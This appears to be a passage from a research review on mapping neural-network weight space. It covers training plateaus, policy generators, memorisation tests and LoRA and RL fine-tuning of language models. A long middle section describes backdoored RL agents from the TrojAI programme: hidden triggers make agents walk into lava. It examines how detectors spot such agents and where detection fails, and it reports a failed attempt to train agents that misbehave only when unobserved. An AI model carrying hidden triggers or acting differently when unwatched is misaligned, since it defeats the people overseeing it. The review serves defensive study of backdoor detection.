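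They then consider an idealised learner that has seen n episodes and updates its beliefs by a version of Bayes' rule. It concentrates on the region of weight space with the lowest value of

nG + λ log n

With few episodes the second term matters more, so a simple policy can win despite its higher regret. The learner switches from the simple policy to a better but more complex one when

n / log n = Δλ / ΔG

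where Δλ is the gap in complexity and ΔG the gap in regret. If Δλ were 98 and ΔG were 0.1, the switch would come at about 8,900 episodes. The theory predicts that training should move in jumps, with regret falling and λ rising at each one.

Elliott and colleagues tested this on a mouse looking for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The grid has only 14,520 possible states, so they could calculate the regret exactly. Training went through three plateaus, and the table gives the estimated λ in each, averaged over 25 runs.

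| Plateau | What the mouse does | λ (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Moves up or left at random | 28 (6) |
| Second | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 (47) |
| Third | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 (85) |

A mouse from the second plateau looks competent whenever the cheese is in the corner, but it has only learned to go to the corner, wherever the cheese is.

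The proof applies to the idealised learner, and how it relates to gradient descent is an open question. The proof's main condition holds in deterministic environments but can fail where chance affects the outcome. Still, the experiment suggests that a map made from snapshots of training may have clusters with little between them because agents spend most of their training on plateaus. The estimated λ also declined slowly during the last plateau while the policy hardly changed, so the weights kept moving after the behaviour had settled.

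### Generating a policy to order

If trained agents occupy only some parts of weight space, a generator has to learn where those parts are. The checkpoint generator of Peebles and colleagues takes a network's current weights and a target loss, and outputs weights that should reach that target. Zeng and colleagues note that the generator can turn random weights into a working classifier in one step, and that its published collection includes Cart-Pole agents as well as image classifiers.

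Faccio and colleagues built a generator that takes a desired return c as its command. It outputs a policy's weights G(c), and a value function V estimates their return from the policy's actions in probing states. Training reduces

(V(G(c)) − c)²

so that the policy's estimated return matches the command. There is no ready-made population. The generator produces a policy, the policy plays an episode, and the result goes into a store of examples for training both networks. The next command asks for slightly more than the best return so far, and adding 20 worked well. A much larger request would take the generator outside the range of its training data.

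The policies had two hidden layers of 256 units, and so had too many weights to produce at once. Faccio and colleagues therefore divided each weight matrix into square blocks and trained one small network to produce every block from the command and a short code for the block's position. In Swimmer and Hopper, the method learned faster than augmented random search and reached the same final return. A single trained generator could also produce policies at any level of return it had seen in training.

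The generator shows much less of weight space than a map does. Apart from some added noise, it produces one policy for each command, so its policies lie on a single curve through weight space, ordered by return. Two Cart-Pole agents that lean in opposite directions but last equally long can't both be on that curve.

### A diffusion pipeline, step by step

A diffusion model can produce many different outputs for the same command because it starts from random noise. In *Policy Network Diffusion*, Liu and Ye (2026) use one to generate policies for 30 environments. They did the work in 2024 and call it the first of its kind, but Hegde, Batra and colleagues had used a diffusion model on an archive of policies in 2023.

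Liu and Ye collected the pipeline's training data from a single run in each environment. They trained one PPO agent until it stopped improving, then continued training it, typically for as many steps again, and saved 200 snapshots during the continued training.

Next, an autoencoder compresses the snapshots. It cuts each weight vector into patches of 2,048 weights and turns each patch into 32 numbers. A Cart-Pole network with 4,610 weights needs three patches, so its code z has 96 numbers. The autoencoder learns by reducing the squared error in the weights, not in the actions. Training on weight error is less risky than usual here because snapshots of one run share the same order of hidden units.

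The diffusion model then learns to remove noise from the codes. A code goes through 1,000 steps, each of which shrinks it slightly and adds a little noise:

z_t = √(1 − β_t) · z_{t−1} + √β_t · ε

Here ε is fresh random noise and β_t rises from 0.0001 to 0.02. By the end, less than 1 per cent of the original code remains. A network ε_ψ receives a noisy code, the step number t and a label i for the environment, and training reduces its error in predicting the noise:

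‖ε − ε_ψ(z_t, i, t)‖²

To generate a policy, Liu and Ye start from pure noise, use the network to remove noise step by step, and pass the final code through the decoder.

The table compares the average returns of 200 generated networks per environment with those of the original agent. The reported spread is in brackets. One version of the generator learned from a single environment and the other from all 30.

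| Environment | Original agent | Generator for one environment | Generator for all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 500 (0) | 500 (0) | 500 (0) |
| Hopper | 961 (117) | 1,006 (0.6) | 1,009 (0.3) |
| Half-cheetah | 5,079 (1,314) | 5,920 (66) | 1,949 (70) |
| Ant | 996 (716) | 1,067 (414) | 505 (141) |
| Walker | 2,703 (707) | 3,124 (296) | 3,031 (265) |
| Humanoid | 706 (158) | 875 (73) | 436 (38) |
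| Breakout | 479 (54) | 395 (7) | 376 (54) |

The single-environment version beat the original agent in 25 of the 30 environments. The shared version did so in 13, although Liu and Ye describe this as most of the environments. In Breakout and the other Atari games, these experiments generated only the layer that chooses the action and kept the rest of the trained network. A separate experiment generated whole Atari networks of about 1.69 million weights, which scored close to the originals.

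These are working policies, but the Hopper result suggests that the scores can be misleading. The generated robots scored 1,006 with almost no variation, which is about the score for standing still, so they probably barely moved. Faccio and colleagues removed the reward for staying upright from their own Hopper experiments because it makes methods like theirs get stuck in this behaviour.

The small spread in several environments also suggests that the 200 generated networks were nearly the same policy. A generator that always returned something close to the average of its 200 snapshots would give this result. The average should work, since policies on the line between two snapshots of the same run are rarely bad. It might even beat the original agent, which would explain the gains. The extra training might also explain them, if the original scores were measured before it. Testing the plain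 average of the snapshots would take little compute and would show whether averaging could account for the gains.

Liu and Ye also tested the generator on eight Atari games it had not seen, giving it recordings of expert play instead of a label. The generated policies played badly at first, but after further training they beat networks that had started from two kinds of random weights in all eight games. In Star Gunner, they scored 49,220, against 21,020 for the better of the two alternatives. The comparison didn't include a network copied from one of the 20 games the generator had seen, which might have given a similar head start.

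### Are the generated networks new?

To test for memorisation, Zeng and colleagues find the distance from each generated network θ to the nearest training network,

minᵢ ‖θ − θᵢ‖

and compare it with the distance from each training network to its own nearest neighbour in the training set. If the generator has learned to produce new networks, the two distances should be similar. The generator of Peebles and colleagues trains on reordered copies of networks, so for that one Zeng and colleagues checked every possible reordering of each training network before choosing the nearest.

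The table gives the average distances for the four generators tested. Distances cannot be compared across rows because the networks differ in size.

| Generator | What it generates | Generated network to nearest training network | Training network to nearest other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Representations | Image classifiers | 8.1 | 50.0 |
| Peebles and colleagues | Digit classifiers | 2.25 | 3.64 |
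| HyperDiffusion | Networks that store 3D shapes | 7.0 | 109.5 |
| P-diff | Two layers of an image classifier | 5.4 | 0.3 |

P-diff seems to pass only because its training networks were almost identical snapshots of one run. Networks that Zeng and colleagues trained separately were 44.1 from their nearest neighbour, so 5.4 is a small distance.

Since nearby weights can still behave differently, a second test compares mistakes. If I₁ and I₂ are the sets of test images that two classifiers get wrong, their similarity is

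|I₁ ∩ I₂| / |I₁ ∪ I₂|

The similarity between two classifiers is the number of mistakes they share divided by the number of distinct mistakes they make between them. Two classifiers that each make 100 mistakes, 60 of them shared, therefore score 60/140, or 0.43. A generated classifier counts as new if its highest similarity to any training network is low. At equal novelty, P-diff was the only generative method that did better than noisy copies of trained networks, and simply averaging 16 training snapshots worked about as well as P-diff.

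Shorter training, larger or smaller generators and standard remedies for overfitting made no useful difference. A lack of examples may not be the whole explanation. An image generator trained on 2,749 pictures of flowers produced new flowers, while HyperDiffusion, with the same number of examples, reproduced its training networks. Weights may be harder to model than images. Zeng and colleagues estimated that a set of digit classifiers varies in 56 to 86 dimensions, compared with 7 to 12 for the digit pictures. If populations of agents are similar, a two-coordinate map leaves out a great deal.

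Zeng and colleagues tested four generators, but none on policies. From Peebles and colleagues' work, they tested the digit classifiers but not the Cart-Pole agents. Liu and Ye report returns but not distances to the training networks. Their policy generator may be the most important one to test, because its training data resembles P-diff's. The comparison should include separately trained agents and the average of the snapshots. Otherwise, a slightly altered copy of one agent could be mistaken for a new one.

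A version for policies would also need a different measure of behaviour, such as how often two agents choose different actions in the states they visit. In a noisy neighbourhood, a tiny change to a trained agent can make it fall over. Falling over is different behaviour, so novelty should count only when the return is still high.

### What a working generator proves

A generator could store 200 good agents and output one at random with a little noise. Where small changes to the weights barely affect performance, its agents would score as well as the originals, but it would have learned nothing about the space between them. High returns alone can't distinguish it from a generator that has learned that space. They show only that the decoder works near agents it has already seen, which is all a latent-space search needs to find a good policy again.

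A better test would be to train a generator on Cart-Pole agents that lean left or right, leaving out all the balanced ones, and then decode points halfway between the two groups. If balanced agents appeared there, and were far from every training agent even after alignment, position on the map would be meaningful beyond the training examples. The hills that Chang and colleagues found resemble this result, but they trained their generator on the whole population, which may well have included balanced agents.

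Generating new policies doesn't require a map, since the language models that Gross used had no population of trained agents to learn from. Four of the six policies that the models wrote for a transporter with two jobs could also complete three jobs, a task the models had not been shown.

A generator's failure also does not prove that a population has no structure. HyperDiffusion stopped producing recognisable shapes when Zeng and colleagues added just one reordered copy of each network to its training data, even though the copies stored exactly the same shapes as the originals.

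## Can a map expose a backdoor hidden in an agent?

A map can expose a backdoor within a single population of agents. In a US government competition, classifiers given only the weights of small navigation agents separated the backdoored agents from the clean ones almost perfectly. But the classifiers output only the probability that an agent was backdoored and didn't identify the hidden behaviour. There is also little evidence on how well they would work on agents from another source.

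### Why backdoors are a good test

A backdoored agent behaves normally until its trigger appears, then does something harmful. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020) describes an agent for the video game Boxing that averaged a reward of 52.22 in ordinary games and −62.69 in games with the trigger, so anyone who watched only ordinary games would have judged it a good player.

Longer trials help only if the trigger turns up. If it appears in one episode in 10,000, a tester who runs 1,000 episodes will miss it with probability

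(1 − 1/10,000)¹'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

Some triggers never occur in normal play, so no number of ordinary episodes would reveal them. The weights determine the hidden behaviour even if the trigger never appears.

Backdoors also provide clear labels, because a researcher who made the backdoored agents knows exactly which ones they are. Whether a map sorts agents by strategy, by contrast, depends on which signals the researcher chooses to measure. Clean and backdoored agents can perform equally well in ordinary play, so detecting general skill from the weights is little help in telling them apart.

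### The TrojAI agents

Most of the evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. In each round, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a training set of networks labelled clean or backdoored, and teams submitted detectors. NIST then ran the detectors on networks the teams had never seen. Most rounds used networks for images or text, but rounds 14 and 16, both in 2023, used agents. The training set had 238 agents in round 14 and 222 in round 16. Both rounds used two architectures, and all the agents started from random weights.

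NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes the round 14 agents as trained to navigate Lavaworld, a simple grid game. The agent has to get from one corner to the opposite one through a single gap in a line of lava. Stepping into the lava ends the episode. The agent sees only the 7-by-7 block of squares in front of it. In round 16, the lava squares are in random places.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, explains that a backdoored agent goes to the goal in normal conditions but walks into lava when the trigger is present. The game never produces the round 14 trigger by itself and rarely produces the round 16 trigger.

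### Linear weight classification

Huster and colleagues asked whether a flat boundary through weight space could separate clean networks from backdoored ones. The boundary would be a straight line for networks with two weights and its higher-dimensional equivalent for larger networks. Their method requires networks with the same architecture, so that each position in the weight vector corresponds to the same weight in every network.

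The method first selects which parts of the network to use. It trains a small classifier on each block of weights or biases separately, tests it on held-out networks, and keeps the 25 blocks that best separate the two groups. Without this selection, a block with millions of weights could outweigh a smaller but more informative one.

If all the networks descend from a common ancestor, the method first subtracts the ancestor's weights. It then divides each block by its standard deviation, which compares each change with the typical change in that block. Suppose a weight was 0.500 in the ancestor and is 0.501 in a clean network and 0.503 in a backdoored one. The two values look almost the same before subtraction, but afterward they are 0.001 and 0.003. Subtraction alone can't affect whether a flat boundary exists, because it moves every point by the same amount.

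One version of the method then sorts the weights in each block from smallest to largest, because the order of hidden units is arbitrary. Each position in the list now represents a rank, such as the tenth-smallest weight in the block, instead of a particular connection.

Next, the method checks how well each position separates the networks by itself, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The method keeps the 1,000 positions with the largest values of

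|AUCₖ − 0.5|

where AUCₖ is the score for position k.

Finally, logistic regression combines the 1,000 numbers x into a probability that the network has a backdoor:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·x + c))

Training chooses the coefficients a and the constant c to reduce the cross-entropy,

−(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

where N is the number of networks and yᵢ is 1 for a backdoored network and 0 for a clean one. (Huster and colleagues label clean networks −1, but the loss they print needs 0.) A penalty on large coefficients limits overfitting. The sum a·x + c is in effect a map with a single coordinate, but labels determine that coordinate, whereas an autoencoder would find its coordinates without them. A backdoored agent may not stand out at all on a map made without labels.

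Choosing 1,000 positions out of a great many risks picking weights that separate the training networks only by chance. With 60 clean and 60 backdoored networks, the AUC of an unrelated weight varies by about 0.05 through chance. Even if a network had 100,000 weights and none were related to backdoors, the best 1,000 would have AUCs above about 0.64 or below 0.36. The results on the training networks are therefore weak evidence, and the method has to be judged by its score on NIST's hidden networks.

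### How well the detectors did

The table gives the AUC on the hidden agents for several methods. The results in rows three to five are from Reese and colleagues.

| Method | Round 14 | Round 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classification, unsorted | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Linear classification, sorted | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Statistics of the weights | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Order-free network reading histograms of the weights | 0.98 | Not reported |
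| Jacobians at sample states | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Best competing entry, according to Huster and colleagues | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The statistics include each layer's minimum, maximum, mean and spread, along with several measures of its size and structure. A standard classifier takes them as input.

In round 16, linear classification ranked the agents fairly well but gave poor probabilities. The unsorted linear classifier had an AUC of 0.89, but its cross-entropy was 0.69, about the same as giving every agent a 50 per cent chance of a backdoor (ln 2). With an AUC that high, it must have given some agents probabilities that were both extreme and wrong. Giving a clean agent a 99.9 per cent chance of a backdoor adds 6.9 to the total before averaging, compared with 2.3 for a 90 per cent chance. The best competing entry had a cross-entropy of 0.06, though Huster and colleagues point out that their rivals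 generally tailored their methods to each round and they did not.

Weight size probably wasn't the main clue to the backdoor, though it may explain much of the success in predicting agents' scores. Dividing each block by its standard deviation removes its overall size. Among the sorted versions that subtracted no ancestor, this step raised the AUC from 0.99 to 1.00 in round 14 and from 0.81 to 0.87 in round 16.

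Subtracting an ancestor made no difference in either round, which makes sense because the agents didn't have one. The effect of sorting is harder to explain. The next table compares the agents with image classifiers from another competition and from TrojAI's round 11.

| Networks | Starting weights | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, round 14 | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agents, round 16 | Random | 0.89 | 0.87 |
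| Handwritten digits | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Photographs, 10 classes | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Round 11, MobileNet | Common ancestor | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Round 11, ResNet | Common ancestor | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Round 11, vision transformer | Common ancestor | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting made detection work for three of the four sets of image classifiers that started from random weights. The agents also started from random weights, but in round 16 the unsorted method did slightly better on them than the sorted one. The signal in the agents must therefore remain when the hidden units are randomly reordered. It could lie in the biases of the output layer, where each position stands for a fixed action, or in a small shift shared by most weights in a block. A list of the positions the method selected for the agents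 might settle the question, but Huster and colleagues don't report one.

Two later rounds used harder tasks. In round 23 the agent had to remember an object it had seen earlier, and in round 24 a wheeled robot had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. Reese and colleagues report average AUCs of 0.947 and 0.950, but these averages include only detectors that passed a quality threshold, and they cover detectors of every kind, not just those that use weights.

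In both rounds, the detectors were less accurate on agents that earned high rewards. In round 24 they classified 84 per cent of these agents correctly, against 94 per cent of the rest. The gap was similar in round 23, at 85 against 95 per cent, but that round had only 48 agents. Dividing the reported number of verdicts by the 17 detectors gives 40 agents with high rewards and only 8 with lower ones. If the pattern is real, it is worrying, because people usually deploy the agents that perform well.

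### Measuring sensitivity at sample states

The Jacobian method in the first table uses more than the weights. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, and here it shows how much each of the agent's action scores would change if one part of its observation changed slightly. For the small Cart-Pole network, the derivative of action a's score with respect to observation i is

∂qₐ/∂sᵢ = Σⱼ vₐⱼ σ′(wⱼ·s + bⱼ) wⱼᵢ

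where wⱼ and bⱼ are the input weights and bias of hidden unit j, vₐⱼ connects that unit to action a, and σ′ is the slope of σ. Two actions and four observations give eight derivatives per state. Reordering the hidden units or rescaling a relu unit leaves all eight unchanged.

The detector computes these derivatives in a sample of ordinary states, without needing the trigger. It also uses the derivatives of the agent's estimate of future reward and a measure of how evenly the agent spreads probability over its actions. A classifier then learns from labelled agents which patterns indicate a backdoor. In one example from Reese and colleagues, seeing lava counted against moving into it for a clean agent, but not for a backdoored one.

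This resembles the probing states used to predict return, but it records both the agent's responses and how they would change. It can therefore detect a trace of the hidden behaviour in states where the agent still acts normally.

A detector developed on round 14 also transferred to a new task, a version of round 16, where it reached an AUC of 0.98 without any tuning. *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (Acharya, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that the method can also handle modified architectures, which a detector that relies on a fixed list of weights can't. But both rounds use lava grids from the same programme, and in both the backdoored agents walk into lava. A detector that had only learned to look for indifference to lava would pass this test and then miss a backdoor that made the agent do something else.

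### Small networks and large ones

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when a reference set of labelled networks is available, but is much weaker on large, complex models. The method based on weight statistics took 616 seconds to evaluate all the models in round 14 and 1,002 seconds in round 16. It took more than 34 hours in round 13, whose networks detect objects in images, because it extracted many more features and ran a slow calculation on many of the blocks. Its AUC in that round was only 0.75.

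One reason for the weakness is that a large network can produce the hidden behaviour through many tiny changes instead of a few obvious ones. When Reese and colleagues held the dataset and trigger type fixed, detection got worse as the networks grew. They warn that larger networks also give the detector more features, so it needs more examples to avoid overfitting, and that some architectures may show backdoors more clearly than others. Part of the decline could therefore come from having too few labelled networks.

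That shortage would be expensive to fix for large agents. Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needs about 50 training networks to work well, and some of them must contain backdoors.

### A verdict without an explanation

Suppose a detector estimates a 95 per cent chance that an agent has a backdoor. The agent's owner still doesn't know what the trigger is, what the agent would do, or whether the detector is right. Reese and colleagues list this lack of explicit evidence as a weakness of weight analysis. The owner of a small agent can throw it away and train another, but replacing a large agent is an expensive response to a false alarm.

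False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones if backdoors are rare. If half of all agents had backdoors, a detector that flags 90 per cent of backdoored agents and 10 per cent of clean ones would be correct in 90 per cent of its alarms. If only one agent in 1,000 had a backdoor, the same detector would flag 90 of the 100 backdoored agents in a check of 100,000, along with 9,990 clean ones. Fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms would be correct. The detector's AUC would be the same in both cases.

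It isn't clear what the detectors respond to. Huster and colleagues found that the weight sizes of clean and backdoored image classifiers overlapped almost completely, although one might expect larger weights in a backdoored network because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. A detector given the weight size of every block was still right 64 per cent of the time, and they had no good explanation for why it worked.

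The linear classifier that uses sorted weights can't be recognising the backdoor's own computation, because sorting destroys the information about which weights connect to which. It must be detecting some side effect of how the backdoored networks were trained. This fits the earlier evidence that weights reveal a network's training more readily than they reveal its behaviour. A good control would be a set of clean agents whose training was just as unusual but taught them nothing harmful. If the detector flagged those too, it would be detecting unusual training rather than backdoors.

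Another method, trigger inversion, searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. A person can then test any input it finds. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) applies the idea to competitive games, where an opponent's actions can be the trigger, and searches for actions that make the agent fail. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion more powerful than weight analysis but much more computationally demanding. They suggest using weight analysis to screen many models quickly and trigger inversion to check the suspicious ones.

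An agent's owner can also watch for the trigger while the agent is running. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) found in experiments on the video game Breakout that activity inside the policy network differed when the trigger was present, even if the trigger was hard to spot in the game. The paper's proposed detector learns what activity looks like in clean play and flags anything abnormal, so it doesn't need a population of backdoored agents. However, it can raise an alarm only once the trigger has appeared.

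### Agents from outside the population

Detectors are usually trained and tested on agents from the same process, but a downloaded agent may have a different architecture, training algorithm or kind of backdoor. Linear weight classification can't process a new architecture.

The method can fail even when the test networks have the same architectures as the training networks. In round 13, NIST's test networks came from a different distribution than the training networks and had different triggers. Linear classification had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. The best competing entry, which used a form of trigger inversion, reached 0.93.

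A new trigger alone doesn't always cause this. Huster and colleagues trained 400 networks to classify pictures of clothing, using two different triggers for the backdoored ones. When they trained the sorted detector on one trigger and tested it on the other, its AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00. Without sorting, the AUC was between 0.45 and 0.63. Everything else about the networks was the same, so the sorted detector could presumably rely on traces that both kinds of backdoor left.

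Reese and colleagues also tested whether the teams' detectors were too specialised by running detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the networks from the other two. Many that did well in their own round did poorly in the others. One team's entries became more general over time, and some of its entries for the third of these rounds also did well on the first and reasonably well on the second. A separate test for overfitting found that detectors often did better on their training networks than on hidden ones. But they did no better on the hidden networks used for the public rankings than on a reserved set, so the teams apparently hadn't tuned their entries to the rankings.

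None of these tests used agents. The nearest equivalent is the Jacobian detector's transfer from one lava game to another. A more informative experiment would train a weight-based detector on PPO agents from one laboratory, then test it on backdoored and clean agents that another laboratory trained with a different algorithm. The test needs clean agents to show whether the detector recognizes backdoors or just flags every unfamiliar agent.

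Someone who finds a suspicious agent may also have no population to compare it with, and no classifier can learn the difference between two groups from a single agent. Teams in Round 16 started in this position. Majurski (2023) told them in *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard* that only one example model would be available at first, with more to follow.

Reese and colleagues found that ordinary training can produce hidden flaws that nobody planted. These flaws, which they call natural Trojans, arise when a model learns a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. Elliott and colleagues' mouse that headed for the corner instead of the cheese had a flaw of this kind. It would be labelled clean because nobody had tampered with it, and a detector trained on such labels would learn to pass similar agents.

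The TrojAI evaluators also tested whether agents would learn by themselves to misbehave only when no observer was present. They built simple environments that rewarded this behaviour, but no agent learned it. This left them with no naturally deceptive agents to label, so the programme's results for agents apply only to backdoors that people inserted deliberately.

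## Does the method carry over to language models trained by reinforcement learning?

The method carries over to language models in a modified form. Researchers map how training changed a shared base model and can predict some fine-tuned models' test scores very accurately from that change alone. But most of this work uses ordinary fine-tuning, in which a trained model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning changes the weights differently, so the results may not hold for models trained with it.

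A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes an answer, and an automatic check determines the reward, for example by comparing the answer with the known solution to a maths problem.

### Billions of weights, few independent models

At Chang and colleagues' ratio of 350 networks per weight, a map of language models with 7 billion weights would require about 2.5 trillion models. Storage alone rules out even much smaller populations. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) report in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that a model with 32 billion weights takes up 62 gigabytes, so a thousand of them would take up 62 terabytes.

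Very few organisations train large models from scratch, but many people fine-tune them. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, counted more than 3,000 public fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B and more than 1,000 of Qwen 2.5 7B in July 2025. The fine-tunes of each model form a population with a common ancestor.

### Mapping the change

With a common ancestor, the natural thing to map is the difference ΔW between a weight matrix after fine-tuning and the same matrix in the base model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this difference small enough to handle. It freezes the base matrix W and trains only an addition to it, called an adapter:

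W′ = W + UVᵀ

If W has n rows and m columns, U is n by r and V is m by r, where the rank r is a small number. Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, give an example with n = m = 4,096 and r = 8:

full matrix: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights

adapter: (4,096 + 4,096) × 8 = 65,536 weights

The adapter has 256 times fewer weights than the matrix it modifies. If it covers two such matrices in each of 32 layers, it has about 4.2 million weights in total. At two bytes per weight, a thousand adapters take up about 8 gigabytes, less than one copy of a model with 7 billion weights.

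The shared base also removes most of the ordering problem. Every adapter attaches to the same frozen matrix, so row 10 of ΔW corresponds to the same unit in all of them. Reordering the rows in one adapter would change what the model computes, because the base would keep its old order.

Adapters have a symmetry of their own, though. For any invertible r-by-r matrix R,

(UR)(VR⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = URR⁻¹Vᵀ = UVᵀ

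With r = 1, doubling U and halving V leaves their product unchanged. With r = 8, R has 64 adjustable numbers for each adapted matrix, so the same change to a matrix can be written as two very different lists of weights.

One remedy is to multiply U by Vᵀ, but that brings back all 16.8 million numbers. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, instead rewrite each adapter in a standard form, the singular value decomposition:

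ΔW = Σₖ σₖuₖvₖᵀ

Each of the r terms maps one input direction vₖ to one output direction uₖ, with strength σₖ. Apart from signs and ties between strengths, ΔW alone determines these terms. Computing them directly from U and V was about 90 times faster than decomposing the full matrix.

### Random starts still matter

Even in this standard form, adapters that do nearly the same thing can have very different weights. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compares adapters trained from different random seeds to predict brain activity. The adapters changed the predictions in similar ways (correlation 0.93), but their weight changes were almost at right angles (cosine 0.026).

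The cause is how LoRA training starts. One of the two small matrices, V in the notation above, begins with random numbers and hardly changes during training. ΔW responds only to input directions that V contains, and two random sets of a few directions barely overlap in a space of thousands of dimensions.

*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) reports the same pattern for adapters trained on reasoning problems. The weight changes from two seeds had a cosine between 0.07 and 0.36. In one example at the low end, the main output directions had a cosine of 0.99, while the main input directions had a cosine of only 0.07. Mapmakers could therefore compare only the output directions, or start every adapter from the same V.

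### How many weights does reinforcement learning change?

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights did not change, whereas only 6 to 15 per cent stayed the same after ordinary fine-tuning. The changed weights were spread across almost all the layers, and the change to each matrix had nearly full rank, so a low-rank adapter could not reproduce it exactly.

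Later work disputes the count of changed weights. Language models usually store weights in bfloat16, a format in which the gaps between adjacent values are larger for larger weights. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored any difference up to 0.00001, whatever the size of the weight, whereas Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a tolerance that scales with the weight. Two other studies differ even more. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counts a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1 per cent of the standard deviation of its matrix, while *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) finds changes almost everywhere in versions of Qwen3-14B.

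| Study | Unchanged after reinforcement learning | Unchanged after ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | 68.5–96% | 6–15% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 36–92% | 0.6–18.8% |
| *What Broke & Why* | 100% | Not reported |
| *How and Why LLMs Generalize* | About 2% | About 2% |

Rounding explains much of the disagreement. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 per cent of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, yet about 99 per cent of the stored values don't change. A bfloat16 weight changes only if the update exceeds roughly 1/256 of its size. For a weight of 0.01, that threshold is about 0.00004, some 13 times the typical update of about 0.000003 at their learning rate. The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which small updates add up, so some weights eventually cross the threshold. When Zhu and colleagues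 raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

So the share of changed weights is a poor measure for a map. The size of the change is more informative, and it seems to be smaller after reinforcement learning. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) divides the total change by the combined size of the weights before and after training. The result was about 0.0014 for two models trained by reinforcement learning, substantially less than after ordinary fine-tuning.

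The training data may matter more than the algorithm, because a model has less to change when it trains on text it would probably have written anyway. Mukherjee and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on a model's own selected answers left about 90 per cent of the weights unchanged. They also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers and which they class as reinforcement learning. DPO left only about 7 per cent of the weights unchanged when the answers were unlike the model's own.

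### Do separate runs change the same weights?

Separate runs change many of the same weights, but in different ways. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model twice with different random seeds. Of the weights that one run changed, 60.5 per cent also changed in the other, compared with 36.7 per cent expected by chance. This test used DPO, in which the model doesn't generate its own answers during training.

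Zhu and colleagues compared five public models trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning, with different data and algorithms. For each pair, they divided the number of weights that both models had changed by the number that either had changed. In the layer they report, the averages were 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The overlap disappeared when they rotated parts of the base model's weights in a way that left its outputs the same. The location of the changes therefore depends heavily on how the base model stores its knowledge. The part of the pattern that all runs share can't be used to tell them apart.

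*Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions of the changes instead. In two pairs of models trained by reinforcement learning, the two models' changes to each layer were almost at right angles. Such changes can still affect many of the same weights. For example, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) change the same two weights but are at right angles, because their inner product is 0.

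Wu and colleagues also merged pairs of models with 7 billion weights and tested them on school maths problems. Merging two models trained by reinforcement learning produced a model that scored below its parents' average, whereas merging two models given ordinary fine-tuning produced one that scored above it. The drop resembles the failures Rahn and colleagues found between separately trained robot policies, except that here the models shared a starting point. But the comparison covers only one pair of each kind, and the models came from different developers, so the training method may not be the only cause.

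If the result holds generally, maps of weight space would be less useful, because models that learned the same skill through reinforcement learning might not be near each other, even if they started from the same base model.

### Predicting test scores from adapters

Putterman and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning with randomly chosen settings to train 2,000 adapters for Qwen2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on school science questions. Each adapter learned from a random subset of the 19 question sources. They then tested whether readers, models that take an adapter's weights as input, could predict its accuracy on a harder set of questions and identify its sources. One reader, GL-net, was their own design and respects the adapters' symmetry.

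| What the reader receives | Accuracy prediction, R² | Sources classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Raw U and V | 0.107 | 51.6% |
| Strengths σₖ only | 0.983 | 55.1% |
| Full product UVᵀ | 0.981 | 62.5% |
| U and V, through GL-net | 0.987 | 60.5% |

The strengths measure the size of the change but not its direction, so they are the same for an adapter and its negative, even though the negative could ruin the model. Yet they predict accuracy almost perfectly, probably because they reflect how much each adapter had learned, as weight statistics do for small agents. Identifying what an adapter had learned from was much harder.

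*W2T* shows the same pattern in larger populations, also from ordinary fine-tuning. For 10,000 adapters of Llama-3.2-3B trained on science questions, predicted and actual accuracy had a correlation of 0.99. For 20,000 adapters that had each trained on a single short text, the reader identified the emotions in the text with an average AUC of only 0.61. The accuracy test again varied the learning rate and the length of training, and included no reader given only the strengths.

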